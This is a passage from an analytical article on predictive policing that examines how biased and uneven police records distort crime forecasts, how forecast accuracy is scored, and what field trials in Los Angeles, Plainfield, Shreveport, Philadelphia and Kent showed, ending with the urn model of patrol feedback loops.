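Drug possession is an extreme case, because police records of it depend almost entirely on where officers look. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) reports that after New York police began concentrating on minor disorder in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Arrests by public housing officers rose from none to 3,769, while arrests by transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. These arrests could have measured drug use only if public smoking had increased about twentyfold and moved from the subway to public housing.

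### The Oakland drug study

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what a forecasting model would do with Oakland police records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011. They compared the records with an estimate of where drug users lived.

Lum and Isaac estimated the number of drug users in each square of the map by combining answers to the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's census data. People lie about drugs in health surveys, but Lum and Isaac argue that drug users have much more reason to hide their use from the police.

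The two maps differed sharply. Police had recorded drug arrests mostly in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, which are largely non-white, low-income areas. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform across the city, so the estimated number of users in each square depended mainly on its population.

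Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. For every day of 2011, they forecast drug crime in each square and noted which squares the algorithm flagged for patrol. Most of the flagged squares were already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have been subject to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. Low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately.

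That test assumed that extra patrols do not find extra crime. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the drug crimes observed in each flagged square and included the additions in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rate in flagged squares and the rate elsewhere then kept growing. Isaac later described this step as a 20% chance of discovering more crime, which is a different procedure, since a 20% increase adds nothing on a day with no recorded crime. In both versions the researchers assumed the 20% figure, and nobody had measured how much more crime extra patrols in Oakland would find.

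Oakland police never used these forecasts to direct patrols either. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions. The city had approved $158,400 over two years for the software, but the police cancelled the contract. According to The Appeal, an internal committee had found no credible evidence that PredPol reduced crime and was worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

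**Objections to the study.** PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) published the researchers' reply a month after the article. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that they chose drugs because health surveys offered something to compare the police data with, and notes that the US Justice Department's research arm was running a forecasting competition that included drug crime. Isaac adds that in emails to San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013, a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crime among the offences the company predicted. The emails weaken PredPol's denial, but the study used drug records and did not test burglary forecasts.

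Critics also complained that the study used arrests, whereas PredPol uses crime reports. HRDAG explains that the article referred to arrests to simplify for general readers, and that the data included drug incidents in which police arrested nobody. This only partly answers the complaint, because officers discover most drug offences themselves, whether or not they make an arrest. A report of drug possession is therefore much more like a drug arrest than like a householder's report of a burglary.

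The objection that people often use drugs away from home is harder to dismiss. The authors answer that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. But people who use drugs at nightclubs are still away from home, and the remaining incidents included dealing, which the authors accept is less likely to happen near the dealer's address. An estimate based on residents' characteristics would also miss an open-air drug market that draws buyers from across the city. These errors would have to be enormous to account for a 200-fold difference in arrests, but the real mismatch between drug crime and police records of it could be much smaller than the maps suggest.

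The second simulation does not depend on where people use drugs. Even if the records began as a fair sample of crime, adding the crimes that extra patrols discover would make them unrepresentative.

Later work does not show the same racial pattern everywhere. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated forecasts from Baltimore's crime records and found that the forecasts sometimes sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods.

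### Forecasts from victims' reports alone

Excluding drug offences and arrests removes most of the incidents that police discover, but it leaves differences in how often victims report crimes. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated a city whose police used only victims' reports.

They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce had surveyed about 10,000 residents and published results for each of the city's 19 urban districts. The US survey doesn't provide district-level results for any city. Across Bogotá's districts, 5% to 18% of residents were victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims told the police.

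Usaquén had the highest share of victims and the lowest rate of reporting. It had 180 victims per 1,000 residents, but only about 23 of them went to the police. Kennedy had 130 victims per 1,000 residents, and about 36 of them reported the crime. Police who relied on reports would conclude that Kennedy was the more dangerous district.

The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes in proportion to each district's population and share of victims. They then deleted crimes at random until the fraction left in each district matched its reporting rate. They trained one self-exciting model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones, using about four years of data for each. On each of the next 189 days, they marked the 50 one-kilometre squares, about 5.7% of the city, where each model predicted the most crime. They ran the simulation 50 times.

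With complete data, the model marked about the right number of squares as hot spots in every district. When it had only reported crimes, it marked on average 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén. In Kennedy it marked 126.1%, or about 3.3 squares too many.

The researchers also worked out how much crime a square needed before the model would mark it. The figures below are for the model trained on reported crimes. They are expected crimes per square per day in a simulation with one-fortieth of Bogotá's population, so they are useful only for comparing districts.

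| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who told police | Lowest true crime rate in a marked square, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get a patrol. With complete data, the threshold was around 0.5 in all the districts that regularly had hot spots. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crime in each square, produced similar distortions when the researchers trained it on reported crimes, which suggests that changing the formula would not solve the problem.

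These results undercut the claim that victims' reports make a forecast neutral, but they do not show that the error always disadvantages the poor. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Kennedy, where the model assigned too many patrols, is mostly working-class and poor. Akpinar and colleagues found no simple relationship between a district's wealth and the error in its forecasts.

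American research on who reports crime is also mixed. Brantingham cites national figures in which white victims were less likely to report crimes than Black or Latino victims. Isaac cites a study of the years 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims as a group were less likely to report than white victims. Akpinar and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, and 25–33% of assaults involving other racial pairings. A police department cannot safely use the income or race of a neighbourhood's residents to guess whether they under-report crime.

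The Bogotá simulation makes simplifications that could affect its results. The survey recorded where victims lived, and the simulation used this as the location of the crime. It also kept reporting rates fixed and left out any effect of patrols. But police numbers may influence reporting. Isaac describes a 1998 study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% higher reporting rate for household thefts. The effect is small, but it means even crime reports may depend partly on where police are.

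### What police do with a report

The police control the second and third filters. Wu and Frias-Martinez describe research in an area called Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class. Residents of racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

Brantingham tested how much misclassification it takes to distort the PredPol formula. He generated an artificial series of 620 crimes using background and aftershock values he had chosen, so he knew what the estimates should be. He then removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes at random, as if officers had downgraded burglaries to lesser offences, and had the computer estimate the values again. In a matching test he added crimes, as if officers had upgraded lesser offences.

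The estimates varied from one artificial series to the next even without any misclassification. Removing crimes generally had no effect distinguishable from this variation until about 20% were removed. Adding crimes became a concern above about 5%. Brantingham expects downgrading to be the more common error because police learn of most crimes from victims.

He acknowledges that random errors are not realistic, and that the results might be quite different if officers misclassified crimes in clusters. He adds that a small error matters most near the cut-off. On a map with room for twenty boxes, a little downgrading can push the twentieth off, while the top box stays in place.

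His thresholds are also less reassuring because normal variation raises a box's estimate at some times and lowers it at others, whereas a habit of downgrading always lowers it. Suppose boxes have a background rate of 0.50 in one district and 0.48 in another. If officers downgrade a tenth of the burglaries in the first district, its estimated rates will fall to about 0.45. Each estimate could look normal on its own, yet on average the district with more burglary would now rank lower. Uneven reporting can also cause far larger errors than any Brantingham tested. In the example of districts A and B, differences in reporting alone leave B with half as many recorded burglaries as A.

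**Records from unlawful policing.** Some errors in police records are deliberate. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes a survey in which more than a hundred retired New York police commanders said that pressure to show falling crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures. Commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. Other officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. A department that did both would record too few serious crimes and too many drug offences.

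Richardson and her co-authors looked for American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal practices. They found thirteen. In nine of them, records from the period of unlawful policing were available to the forecasting systems. The authors describe three in detail:

- In Chicago, such records went directly into the city's system, which scored named people.
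- In New Orleans, the authors judged the risk that police had used such records, or could use them, to be extremely high.
- In Maricopa County, Arizona, there was extensive evidence of biased policing, but too little public information about the software to assess the risk properly. Akpinar and colleagues note that one police department in the county used PredPol and another used risk-terrain modelling.

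The study is good evidence that departments fail to keep tainted records out of their models. It found few if any efforts by police or vendors to deal with the problem. It also reports that court settlements make police change their conduct but do little or nothing about the data recorded earlier.

The study does not show how much the tainted records altered any forecast, because it compared official findings of misconduct with public information about the software and did not run the models. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the suspect records and compare the maps. The result would depend on the offence. False drug arrests would not change a map based only on car theft, but crimes that police had talked victims out of reporting would be missing from any map of those offences.

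### Attempts to correct for uneven reporting

One way to correct for underreporting is to divide the number of recorded crimes by the reporting rate. If residents report 35% of burglaries, 35 reports imply 100 burglaries. Akpinar and colleagues tried this in their simulation, dividing the prediction for each square by the known reporting rate of its district. This brought the number of predicted hot spots in each district closer to the true number, but the model often picked the wrong squares.

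A district's reporting rate cannot be used to correct the counts for small areas within it, because it does not show which streets the unreported crimes were on. Suppose that two squares in Usaquén each have ten crimes in a month. At a reporting rate of 13%, police should expect one or two reports from each, but by chance they might get three from one square and none from the other. Dividing by 0.13 gives 23 crimes for the first and still none for the second. The correction makes the district's total about right, but it widens the gap between the squares from 3 to 23, when both had the same number of crimes. To avoid this, a city would have to survey hundreds of small areas separately and ask people where the crime happened as well as where they live.

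Wu and Frias-Martinez built the correction into the forecasting model. The model estimates a reporting rate for each census tract, a small area used for population statistics, from conditions such as poverty, unemployment, the share of single mothers and the share of residents who speak no English. It then uses that rate to adjust its predictions. In tests on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, its predictions were fairer across racial and ethnic groups but less accurate than those of models without the correction.

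The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because the researchers could check the predictions only against recorded crimes. A model that correctly predicted unreported crimes would score worse on that test. The correction also assumes that social conditions are a good guide to reporting. In Bogotá they would have been a poor guide, since the wealthy district of Usaquén had the lowest reporting rate.

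A more recent method looks for suspicious records without trying to correct them. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, divided Mexico City into 1,058 hexagons and analysed more than 1.8 million crime records. The software compares each hexagon with others that have similar records, whether or not they are nearby, and measures how much it differs from them in features such as the times and types of crime. A large difference gives officials a reason to investigate. The researchers stress that it is not direct evidence of under-reporting, because an area may be unusual for good reasons, such as land use. The method could also miss under-reporting that many areas share, since their records would look alike.

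Reporting changes over time too. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which models crime policy in Bolivia, counts simulated crimes and simulated reports separately, because a policy that increases trust in the police can produce more reports without more crime. Real departments see only the reports, so if officers gained the trust of a neighbourhood that had stopped calling them, the forecast would show more crime there even if crime had not increased.

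## Whether forecasts are accurate and reduce crime

Even with perfect records, a forecast reduces crime only if the model ranks places well, officers go to the places it marks, and their presence prevents crime there. Vendors tend to cite falling crime without showing that these conditions were met. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015), a study for London's Metropolitan Police, quotes a PredPol claim that residential burglaries had halved since the same period a year earlier. Burglary might have fallen anyway, and the figure does not show whether officers visited the marked places.

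### How to score a forecast

Suppose a city has 5,000 boxes and ten burglaries a shift, each in a different box. A box picked at random has a 0.2% chance of a burglary during a shift. A model flags 20 boxes a shift, and over 100 shifts, burglaries occur in 20 of the 2,000 flagged boxes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 20 hits in 2,000 flagged boxes | 1% |
| Share of crimes captured | 20 of 1,000 burglaries | 2% |
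| Improvement on chance | 1% divided by 0.2% | 5 times |

This model beats chance fivefold, but 99 in 100 flagged boxes see no burglary, so a vendor and a critic could describe it very differently and both be truthful. An officer who visits flagged boxes has five times as many chances to prevent a burglary as one who visits boxes at random, but still only one chance per 100 visits on average. The share of burglaries that occur in flagged boxes also limits what the patrols can achieve. If they stopped every one of those burglaries and had no effect elsewhere, the city's total would fall by 2%.

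Researchers often report the improvement over chance as a *predictive accuracy index*, the share of crimes captured divided by the share of the area flagged. Here it is 2% divided by 0.4%, or five. The index is a poor way to compare places. In tests by Mohler and colleagues, the PredPol model scored 85.2 in Maidstone, a police division in Kent, and 3.5 in Southwest Los Angeles. The model captured only about twice as large a share of crime in Maidstone as in Southwest Los Angeles, but Maidstone is more than eleven times as large, so twenty boxes cover a much smaller share of it.

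Deciding whether a forecast came true takes some judgement, because the exact time of a crime is often unknown. A driver who parks at 8 a.m. and finds a broken window at 6 p.m. cannot say during which police shift the theft happened. In the Thames Valley data that Bryant and colleagues used to test four forecasting models, only 36% of thefts from vehicles and 45% of domestic burglaries could be placed within a single shift. Researchers can assign the other crimes to the midpoint of the possible period or divide them between shifts, and the choice affects the forecast's accuracy score.

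Recorded crime locations can be wrong too. Bryant and colleagues cite research by West Midlands Police and the University of Salford in which records gave the correct location for only 31% of robberies. The average error was 193 metres, more than the width of a forecast box in Los Angeles, so a forecast that marked the right street could still be counted as a miss.

### The Plainfield forecasts

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The software made 23,760 forecasts from late February to mid-December 2018, about eighty a day. Police cars entered the forecast area during the forecast shift for only 129 of them. The department had paid $20,500 for the software's first year, but officials said it had never used the software to direct patrols and that even those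 visits were coincidences.

Plainfield police largely ignored the software's forecasts, so patrols could hardly have deterred the crimes it predicted. This made Plainfield a good place to test the software's ranking. The Markup left out the boxes that police had visited and compared the other 23,631 forecasts with crime reports. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a report of the predicted type of crime in the predicted place and shift.

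The number of forecasts explains much of this result. Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days, just over one a day, compared with eighty forecasts a day. Even if every crime had matched one forecast, the hit rate would have been only 1.4%. PredPol told the police in Elgin, Illinois, that its software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) concludes that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but does not calculate how accurate random guesses would be. Its counts allow a rough estimate. Plainfield had 139 robberies and aggravated assaults, about one every two days, and each shift covered just under half a day, so an average shift had about 0.22 of them. The software flagged around 360 different locations over the whole period. If all these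 crimes had happened at flagged locations, one picked at random from these would have had about a 0.06% chance of a robbery or aggravated assault during a shift. The Markup enlarged the flagged boxes from 500 to 600 feet to allow for address errors, which raises the chance to about 0.09%.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes recorded | 139 | 116 |
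| Crimes matched by a forecast | 20 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Hit rate by chance, rough upper estimate | 0.09% | 0.07% |

By this estimate, the forecasts of robbery and assault were about six times better than chance, but the burglary forecasts may have been little better than a random choice from the software's list of locations. This is surprising because the self-exciting model is best justified for burglary, though eight matches are too few to support a firm conclusion.

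Beating chance is also a low standard, because no police department patrols at random. A fairer test would compare the forecasts with a map of the previous year's crimes, but The Markup did not do this. Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from their own experience.

### The Los Angeles trial

Plainfield's police did not follow the forecasts, so the city's results cannot show whether acting on them deters crime. The Los Angeles trial of 2011 to 2013 tested both how well the algorithm ranked places and whether the patrols reduced crime. In three divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, the algorithm and a human analyst each drew a map with twenty boxes for every shift. A random number then decided which map officers would receive for the next 24 hours. The two maps looked alike, and neither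 officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Across the divisions, the trial covered 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with an analyst's.

To test accuracy without the influence of patrols, Mohler and colleagues scored maps in Southwest on days when officers did not receive them. They ran a similar test in two Kent divisions, where no officers received the maps. They also tried the simplest kind of hot-spot map, which ranks boxes by the number of crimes in the past week.

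| Share of crimes captured | Algorithm | Analyst | Seven-day count | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

The algorithm clearly ranked places better than the analysts did. It also beat the seven-day count, but that was a weak comparison because the algorithm used a year of data. A simple ranking by the past year's crimes might have done nearly as well, since most of the algorithm's boxes stayed the same for weeks, but the published comparison does not include one. The algorithm's hit rate was low, at about 1%, much as in the invented city. When officers had its maps, 81 crimes happened in roughly 8,700 flagged boxes.

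Officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the boxes on days with the algorithm's maps and 552 on days with the analysts' maps. To estimate the effect on crime, Mohler and colleagues plotted each day's crimes in a division against the minutes of patrol in the boxes. On days with the algorithm's maps, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average patrol time, this amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the 58 expected with no patrols in the boxes.

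The corresponding figure for the analysts' maps was 3.5%, which could have been due to chance. Mohler and colleagues projected that using the algorithm across Los Angeles would save about $17 million a year, compared with $8 million for the analysts' maps.

These projections depend on the gap between 7.4% and 3.5% being real, but the trial was too small to establish that. If the two estimates are independent, the published margins of error imply that the true gap could be anything from about 14 percentage points in the algorithm's favour to 6 in the analysts'. In a 2018 paper that mainly compares arrests under the two kinds of map, Brantingham and colleagues accept that the data cannot show that crime fell more with the algorithm. Yet they open the paper by saying that the trials provided evidence that the algorithm prevented twice as much crime. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's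 guide to which programmes work, wrongly describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant difference from the analysts' maps.

The 7.4% estimate may be biased, because the experiment randomized which map officers received but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went when they had time, and they probably had more time on quiet days, so fewer crimes could have led to more patrol minutes instead of the other way round. Randomization does protect the comparison between the maps, because this problem would affect both equally.

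A simpler check is to compare total crime on days with each set of maps. Foothill recorded 346 target crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's maps and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood recorded 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's maps and 8.9 with the analyst's. These differences are far too small to show that the algorithm's maps prevented more crime. The published totals for Southwest omit some of the analyst's shifts, so they can't be compared fairly.

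The estimated 7.4% fall in crime across a division is also hard to explain by prevention inside the boxes alone. The boxes contained only about 4% of target crime on days when officers had the algorithm's maps, and just under 5% in the Southwest test without patrols. Patrols would therefore have had to prevent a good deal of crime outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues suggest this could happen because an offender who sees a patrol car may avoid committing crimes for hours, but they did not measure this effect.

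Two of the seven researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board. They disclosed these ties in the paper, and their published tables are detailed enough for others to find the weaknesses. But because the result has commercial value to the researchers, people without a stake in it need to confirm it.

### Shreveport, Philadelphia and Kent

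RAND, an American research organisation, evaluated an independent trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. Three police districts received maps from a predictive model, while three similar districts used conventional maps of recent clusters of property crime. Both groups had money for overtime patrols, so the trial tested what predictions add to ordinary hot-spot policing.

The Shreveport model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot square during the coming month. It coloured a square orange if the chance was 40% to 60%, and red if it was higher. These figures look much better than a 1% hit rate mainly because the forecast covered a whole month and six kinds of crime, from burglary to theft from shops and other businesses. A 60% chance over a month is about 3% a day, and officers still had to choose which day to patrol.

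RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictive maps. With six districts and small monthly counts, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The police also did not follow the plan. They never held the monthly meetings where commanders were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours they devoted to the programme fell by more than 60% over the course of the trial.

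In the first four months, property crime in the two districts under one command fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts. That command assigned dedicated cars that did not answer routine calls, and its officers questioned neighbours after a crime in a marked square. The third district, under another command, put in fewer hours and showed no significant change. The early fall may therefore have come from the extra effort or the tactics, and RAND could not separate their effects from those of the maps. The fall did not last as the effort declined.

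The predictive districts cost $13,000 to $20,000 (6–10%) less to run, assuming both groups would otherwise have spent the same. RAND suggested that the maps could help officers new to an area, but doubted that police needed a model to draw them.

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, asked what police should do with a forecast once they have it. They used HunchLab, which combined past crimes with data such as land use, income and the density of bus stops. The software marked three boxes in each of twenty police districts for one eight-hour shift a day. The researchers divided the districts at random into four groups of five:

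- In one group, officers heard about the boxes at roll call and visited them when they could.
- In another, a marked police car also patrolled the boxes and did little else.
- A third group used an unmarked car in the same way, often with officers in plain clothes.
- The comparison group carried on as usual, without access to the forecasts.

The experiment targeted property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and violent crime for three months the following winter. Because patrol cars could not stay inside a single city block, the researchers counted crimes in both the predicted squares and the squares around them.

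Property crime was 31% lower with marked cars than in the comparison districts, and about 40% lower in the eight hours after the patrols. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the plausible range for the 31% ran from a fall of 73% to a rise of 78%. Roll-call announcements and unmarked cars did not reduce property crime. Violent crime was 24% higher with marked cars and 56% higher with announcements, but these differences could also be due to chance because the counts were very small. In the five comparison districts, the areas around the boxes had only 24 violent crimes in three months.

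The 31% is no more proof that the marked cars worked than the 56% is proof that telling officers about a forecast causes violence. Ratcliffe and colleagues call their evidence on marked cars modest, but the review table reproduced by the National Academies in 2024 lists a 31% reduction in property crime without mentioning that it was not statistically significant.

HunchLab's forecasts did better than chance. In the comparison districts, the boxes and their surroundings made up about 7% of the area and had about 14% of the property crime. On days with a crime, the boxes alone captured on average between 18% and 33%, depending on the district, of what the best possible choice of three boxes would have captured. The software might have done better in normal use, because the experiment required three boxes even in quiet districts. It also varied its choices slightly at random, because officers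 in another city had complained that returning to the same places was boring.

No group of districts sent marked cars to boxes chosen by an analyst or from a simple count of crimes. Even a clear success would therefore have supported putting dedicated cars in high-crime places, but it would not have shown whether HunchLab picked those places better than either of those methods.

Kent's police had better evidence about the model's ranking than most forces, since PredPol had beaten their own analyst in both divisions tested, but they still stopped using it. BBC News' *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software* reports that the force adopted PredPol in 2013, after street violence fell by 6% during a four-month trial in Medway. With no comparison area reported, a fall of that size over four months could easily have happened without PredPol. Officers found the software useful for planning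 patrols, but Superintendent John Phillips said it was "challenging" to show that it had helped to reduce crime. He told Times Local News that the software "did not predict crime" and had served as a preventative tool. The force let the £100,000-a-year contract lapse in March 2018, according to KentOnline.

### What a model adds to hot-spot policing

The evidence that patrols can reduce crime at hot spots is much stronger than the evidence for predictive software. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which 80% of hot-spot programmes reported noteworthy reductions. In the earlier Philadelphia foot-patrol experiment, which chose its hot spots from three years of crime counts, patrolled areas had 23% fewer crimes than the others. Officers in Philadelphia walked the hot spots for sixteen hours a day, five days a week, while the average box in Los Angeles received 31 minutes of patrol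 a day.

Shorter visits may also work. Bryant and colleagues describe a 90-day test in Sacramento, where officers visited some of the city's 42 hot spots for about 15 minutes every two hours. Serious crime fell by 25% from the year before in the hot spots they visited, and rose by 27% in those that received normal policing.

Supporters of forecasting sometimes cite this evidence in its favor. The R Street Institute, in its July 2026 commentary, calls predictive policing at its most disciplined a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which it says has one of the strongest evidence bases in criminology. It acknowledges that results from other uses of prediction are more mixed. But police achieved the success of hot-spot patrols without a predictive model, which is also an argument against buying one.

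Reviews of the research can blur the distinction between forecasting crime accurately and reducing it. A 2024 review by Youngsub Lee and two colleagues covered 161 studies of place-based prediction. According to the National Academies' summary, 155 of these analyzed past data and mainly measured accuracy. The other six tested police work in the field, and Lee classed their results as showing no, limited or moderate effectiveness.

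The six studies include Shreveport, the Philadelphia experiment with HunchLab and a study of traffic crashes, but not the Los Angeles trial. Anthony Braga and Brenda Bond reported one of the more impressive results, a 19.8% reduction, in 2008, from an experiment that Mohler and colleagues also describe. Braga and Bond matched 34 hot spots in pairs, then compared efforts to solve local problems in one of each pair with routine patrol in the other, so they tested how to police hot spots rather than how to find them. Another of the six, by Carter and colleagues (2021), did find a significant benefit from patrols directed by an index of social harm, which combined crime with drug overdoses. They estimated that every 10.4 minutes of policing prevented $38.60 worth of harm.

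Britain's latest official review, the Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (July 2026), does not settle whether forecasts are accurate or reduce crime, because it covers the conditions that accompany crime rather than the performance of forecasting tools or patrols. It draws on 62 papers and 1,114 statistical analyses, and identifies 49 predictors of higher or lower demand on the police. Deprivation, for instance, is associated with more burglary, robbery and theft, and unemployment with more violent crime. The review was designed to find associations, not causes, and its label of "good evidence" means only that at least seven analyses examined a predictor.

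A list of predictors could help a developer decide what to put into a model, but a police force cannot use it to judge whether the model will choose better streets than last year's crime map. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, is examining around 100 AI tools already in use, some of them for predictive policing, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*.

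There is some evidence that a model can rank places better than a simple map. Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018), in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*, compared methods on police records from part of Bogotá, letting each method mark 10% of the area. Over three test weeks, an average of 59% of crimes fell inside the area marked by a self-exciting model, compared with 46% for a conventional map that spreads each past crime over its surroundings. The paper calls these shares hit rates, but they don't show how many marked squares had no crime.

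A better ranking may still prevent too little extra crime to notice. In Southwest Los Angeles, the algorithm captured 4.7% of crimes and the seven-day count captured 2.9%. If patrols prevented a fifth of the crimes that would otherwise happen in the boxes, using the algorithm would reduce the division's crime by 0.94%, and using the count would reduce it by 0.58%. In a division with 58 crimes a week, the difference is about one crime every five weeks. No trial so far could have detected that difference, and a police chief would have to decide whether it was worth the price of the software.

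### Testing forecasts against police records

All these accuracy scores depend on crimes that entered police records. If officers discover many of those crimes themselves, a model can score well by predicting where officers will be.

Suppose two boxes each have 100 drug sales a month, but officers spend most of their time in the first and discover ten sales there and only two in the second. A model trained on these records will rank the first box higher. If officers keep to their habits, next month's records will again show ten and two, and the forecast will appear accurate when tested against them. A model that ranked the boxes equally would score worse, even though it would be right about drug sales.

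Collecting more police data would not reveal that a less accurate model had scored higher than a better one, because the same patrol habits would produce the new records. The problem is smaller for burglary and car theft, because victims report most of the recorded cases, but uneven reporting can still lead to the same error.

The success rate in the Plainfield analysis depended heavily on which records were counted. It rose from under 0.5% to 18% when The Markup counted a forecast as correct if any kind of crime followed in the box. The reports now included drug possession and alerts from gunshot detectors, and did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each incident. Much of the increase must come from counting nine times as many reports, and some could also reflect places where police were already active.

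Patrols can also make a good forecast look wrong by preventing the crime it predicted. This is why The Markup excluded boxes that police had visited, and why Mohler and colleagues scored maps that officers never received. In Southwest, 46 of 986 crimes fell in the algorithm's boxes when officers did not have its map, and 38 of 981 did when they had it. Mohler and colleagues took the drop as a sign of deterrence, though a difference of eight crimes could be chance. Withholding the map removes the effect of patrols that follow the forecast, but the patrols police were already making still influence the records.

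Data from outside the police can reveal when police records are misleading. One of the six field studies in Lee's review, by Florence and colleagues (2011), used health service records to help direct police and CCTV against violence. Hospital admissions for violence fell from 7 to 5 per 100,000 people in the programme area and rose from 5 to 8 in the comparison area. Woundings recorded by police rose in both, from 54 to 82 in the programme area and from 54 to 114 in the comparison area. Anyone who looked only at police records for the programme area would have concluded that violence had risen by about half, although hospital admissions for it fell.

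## How patrols and forecasts can reinforce each other

The self-exciting model works for earthquakes partly because "you have seismographs everywhere", according to an article quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Police officers are in only a few places at a time, and in a feedback loop the forecasts influence where they patrol.

PredPol's founders accept that patrols and forecasts can reinforce each other in a loop. Mohler and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a self-exciting model can amplify biased arrests, creating hot spots that lead to more arrests of minority residents. The dispute is over how strong this loop is and which crimes it affects.

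### The urn model

In 2018, Ensign and colleagues published a model of the feedback loop that is simple enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and chooses between them each morning by drawing a ball from an urn, red for A and black for B. The officer puts the ball back and, if they discover a crime that day, adds another of the same colour. The balls stand for police records, so the share of red balls is both the forecast for A and the chance of a patrol there.

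Suppose residents report nothing and a visit to either area has a 10% chance of turning up a crime. Patrols should then be split evenly. But if the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, the officer goes to A on about 60% of days and makes about 60% of discoveries there, so about 60% of the balls added are red. On average, the records stay at 60% red instead of moving towards half, because the officer never finds out what happened in the area not visited that day.

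Luck also plays a part, mostly early on. In an urn of ten balls, one more red ball raises the red share from 60% to 64%, but in an urn of a thousand it makes almost no difference. The share therefore wanders at first and then settles, and a second run from the same start would settle somewhere else. In mathematical terms, the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1:

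> long-run share of patrols in A ~ Beta(red balls at the start, black balls at the start)

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the share in A will almost certainly settle between 57% and 66%. Those were the numbers of drug incidents recorded in the two Oakland areas that Ensign and colleagues used. With a history that long, the old records determine where police go, even if the two areas have identical crime from then on.

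Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. From an even start, 100 visits to each area produce about ten red balls and eleven black ones. The officer then goes to B slightly more often, and each visit there is also slightly more productive. The balls accumulate like money in two savings accounts that pay 10% and 11% interest, where both balances grow but the second makes up a rising share of the total. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually always goes to B, although B should get only 52% of the patrols.

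The formula shows why no other split can last. If x is the share of red balls, then on average:

> share of new balls that are red = 0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

The red share of the urn, x, stays constant only when the red share of new balls equals x, which happens at 0 and at 1. Anywhere in between, the red share of new balls is lower than x. At x = 0.5, for example, 47.6% of new balls are red, so the urn's red share falls, and it keeps falling towards zero.

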